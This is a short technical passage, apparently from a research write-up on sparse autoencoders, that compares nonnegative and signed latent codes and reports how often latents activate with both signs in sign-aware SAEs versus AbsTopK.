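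The purpose of the SAE can outweigh both tests. Nonnegative codes suit someone who wants to list the concepts present in a text, because this requires zero to mean absence and each latent to mean one thing. Signed codes make more sense for someone who mainly wants an accurate reconstruction from few latents, or who studies a concept known to have two directions and has labelled examples of both.

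If only some concepts have opposites, separate cutoffs for the two signs are a reasonable compromise, since a latent can then rarely activate with one of the signs. In the sign-aware SAEs, the share of latents that were active often enough with both signs to measure ranged from 4% to 77% across models and sites, compared with 60% to 100% for AbsTopK.
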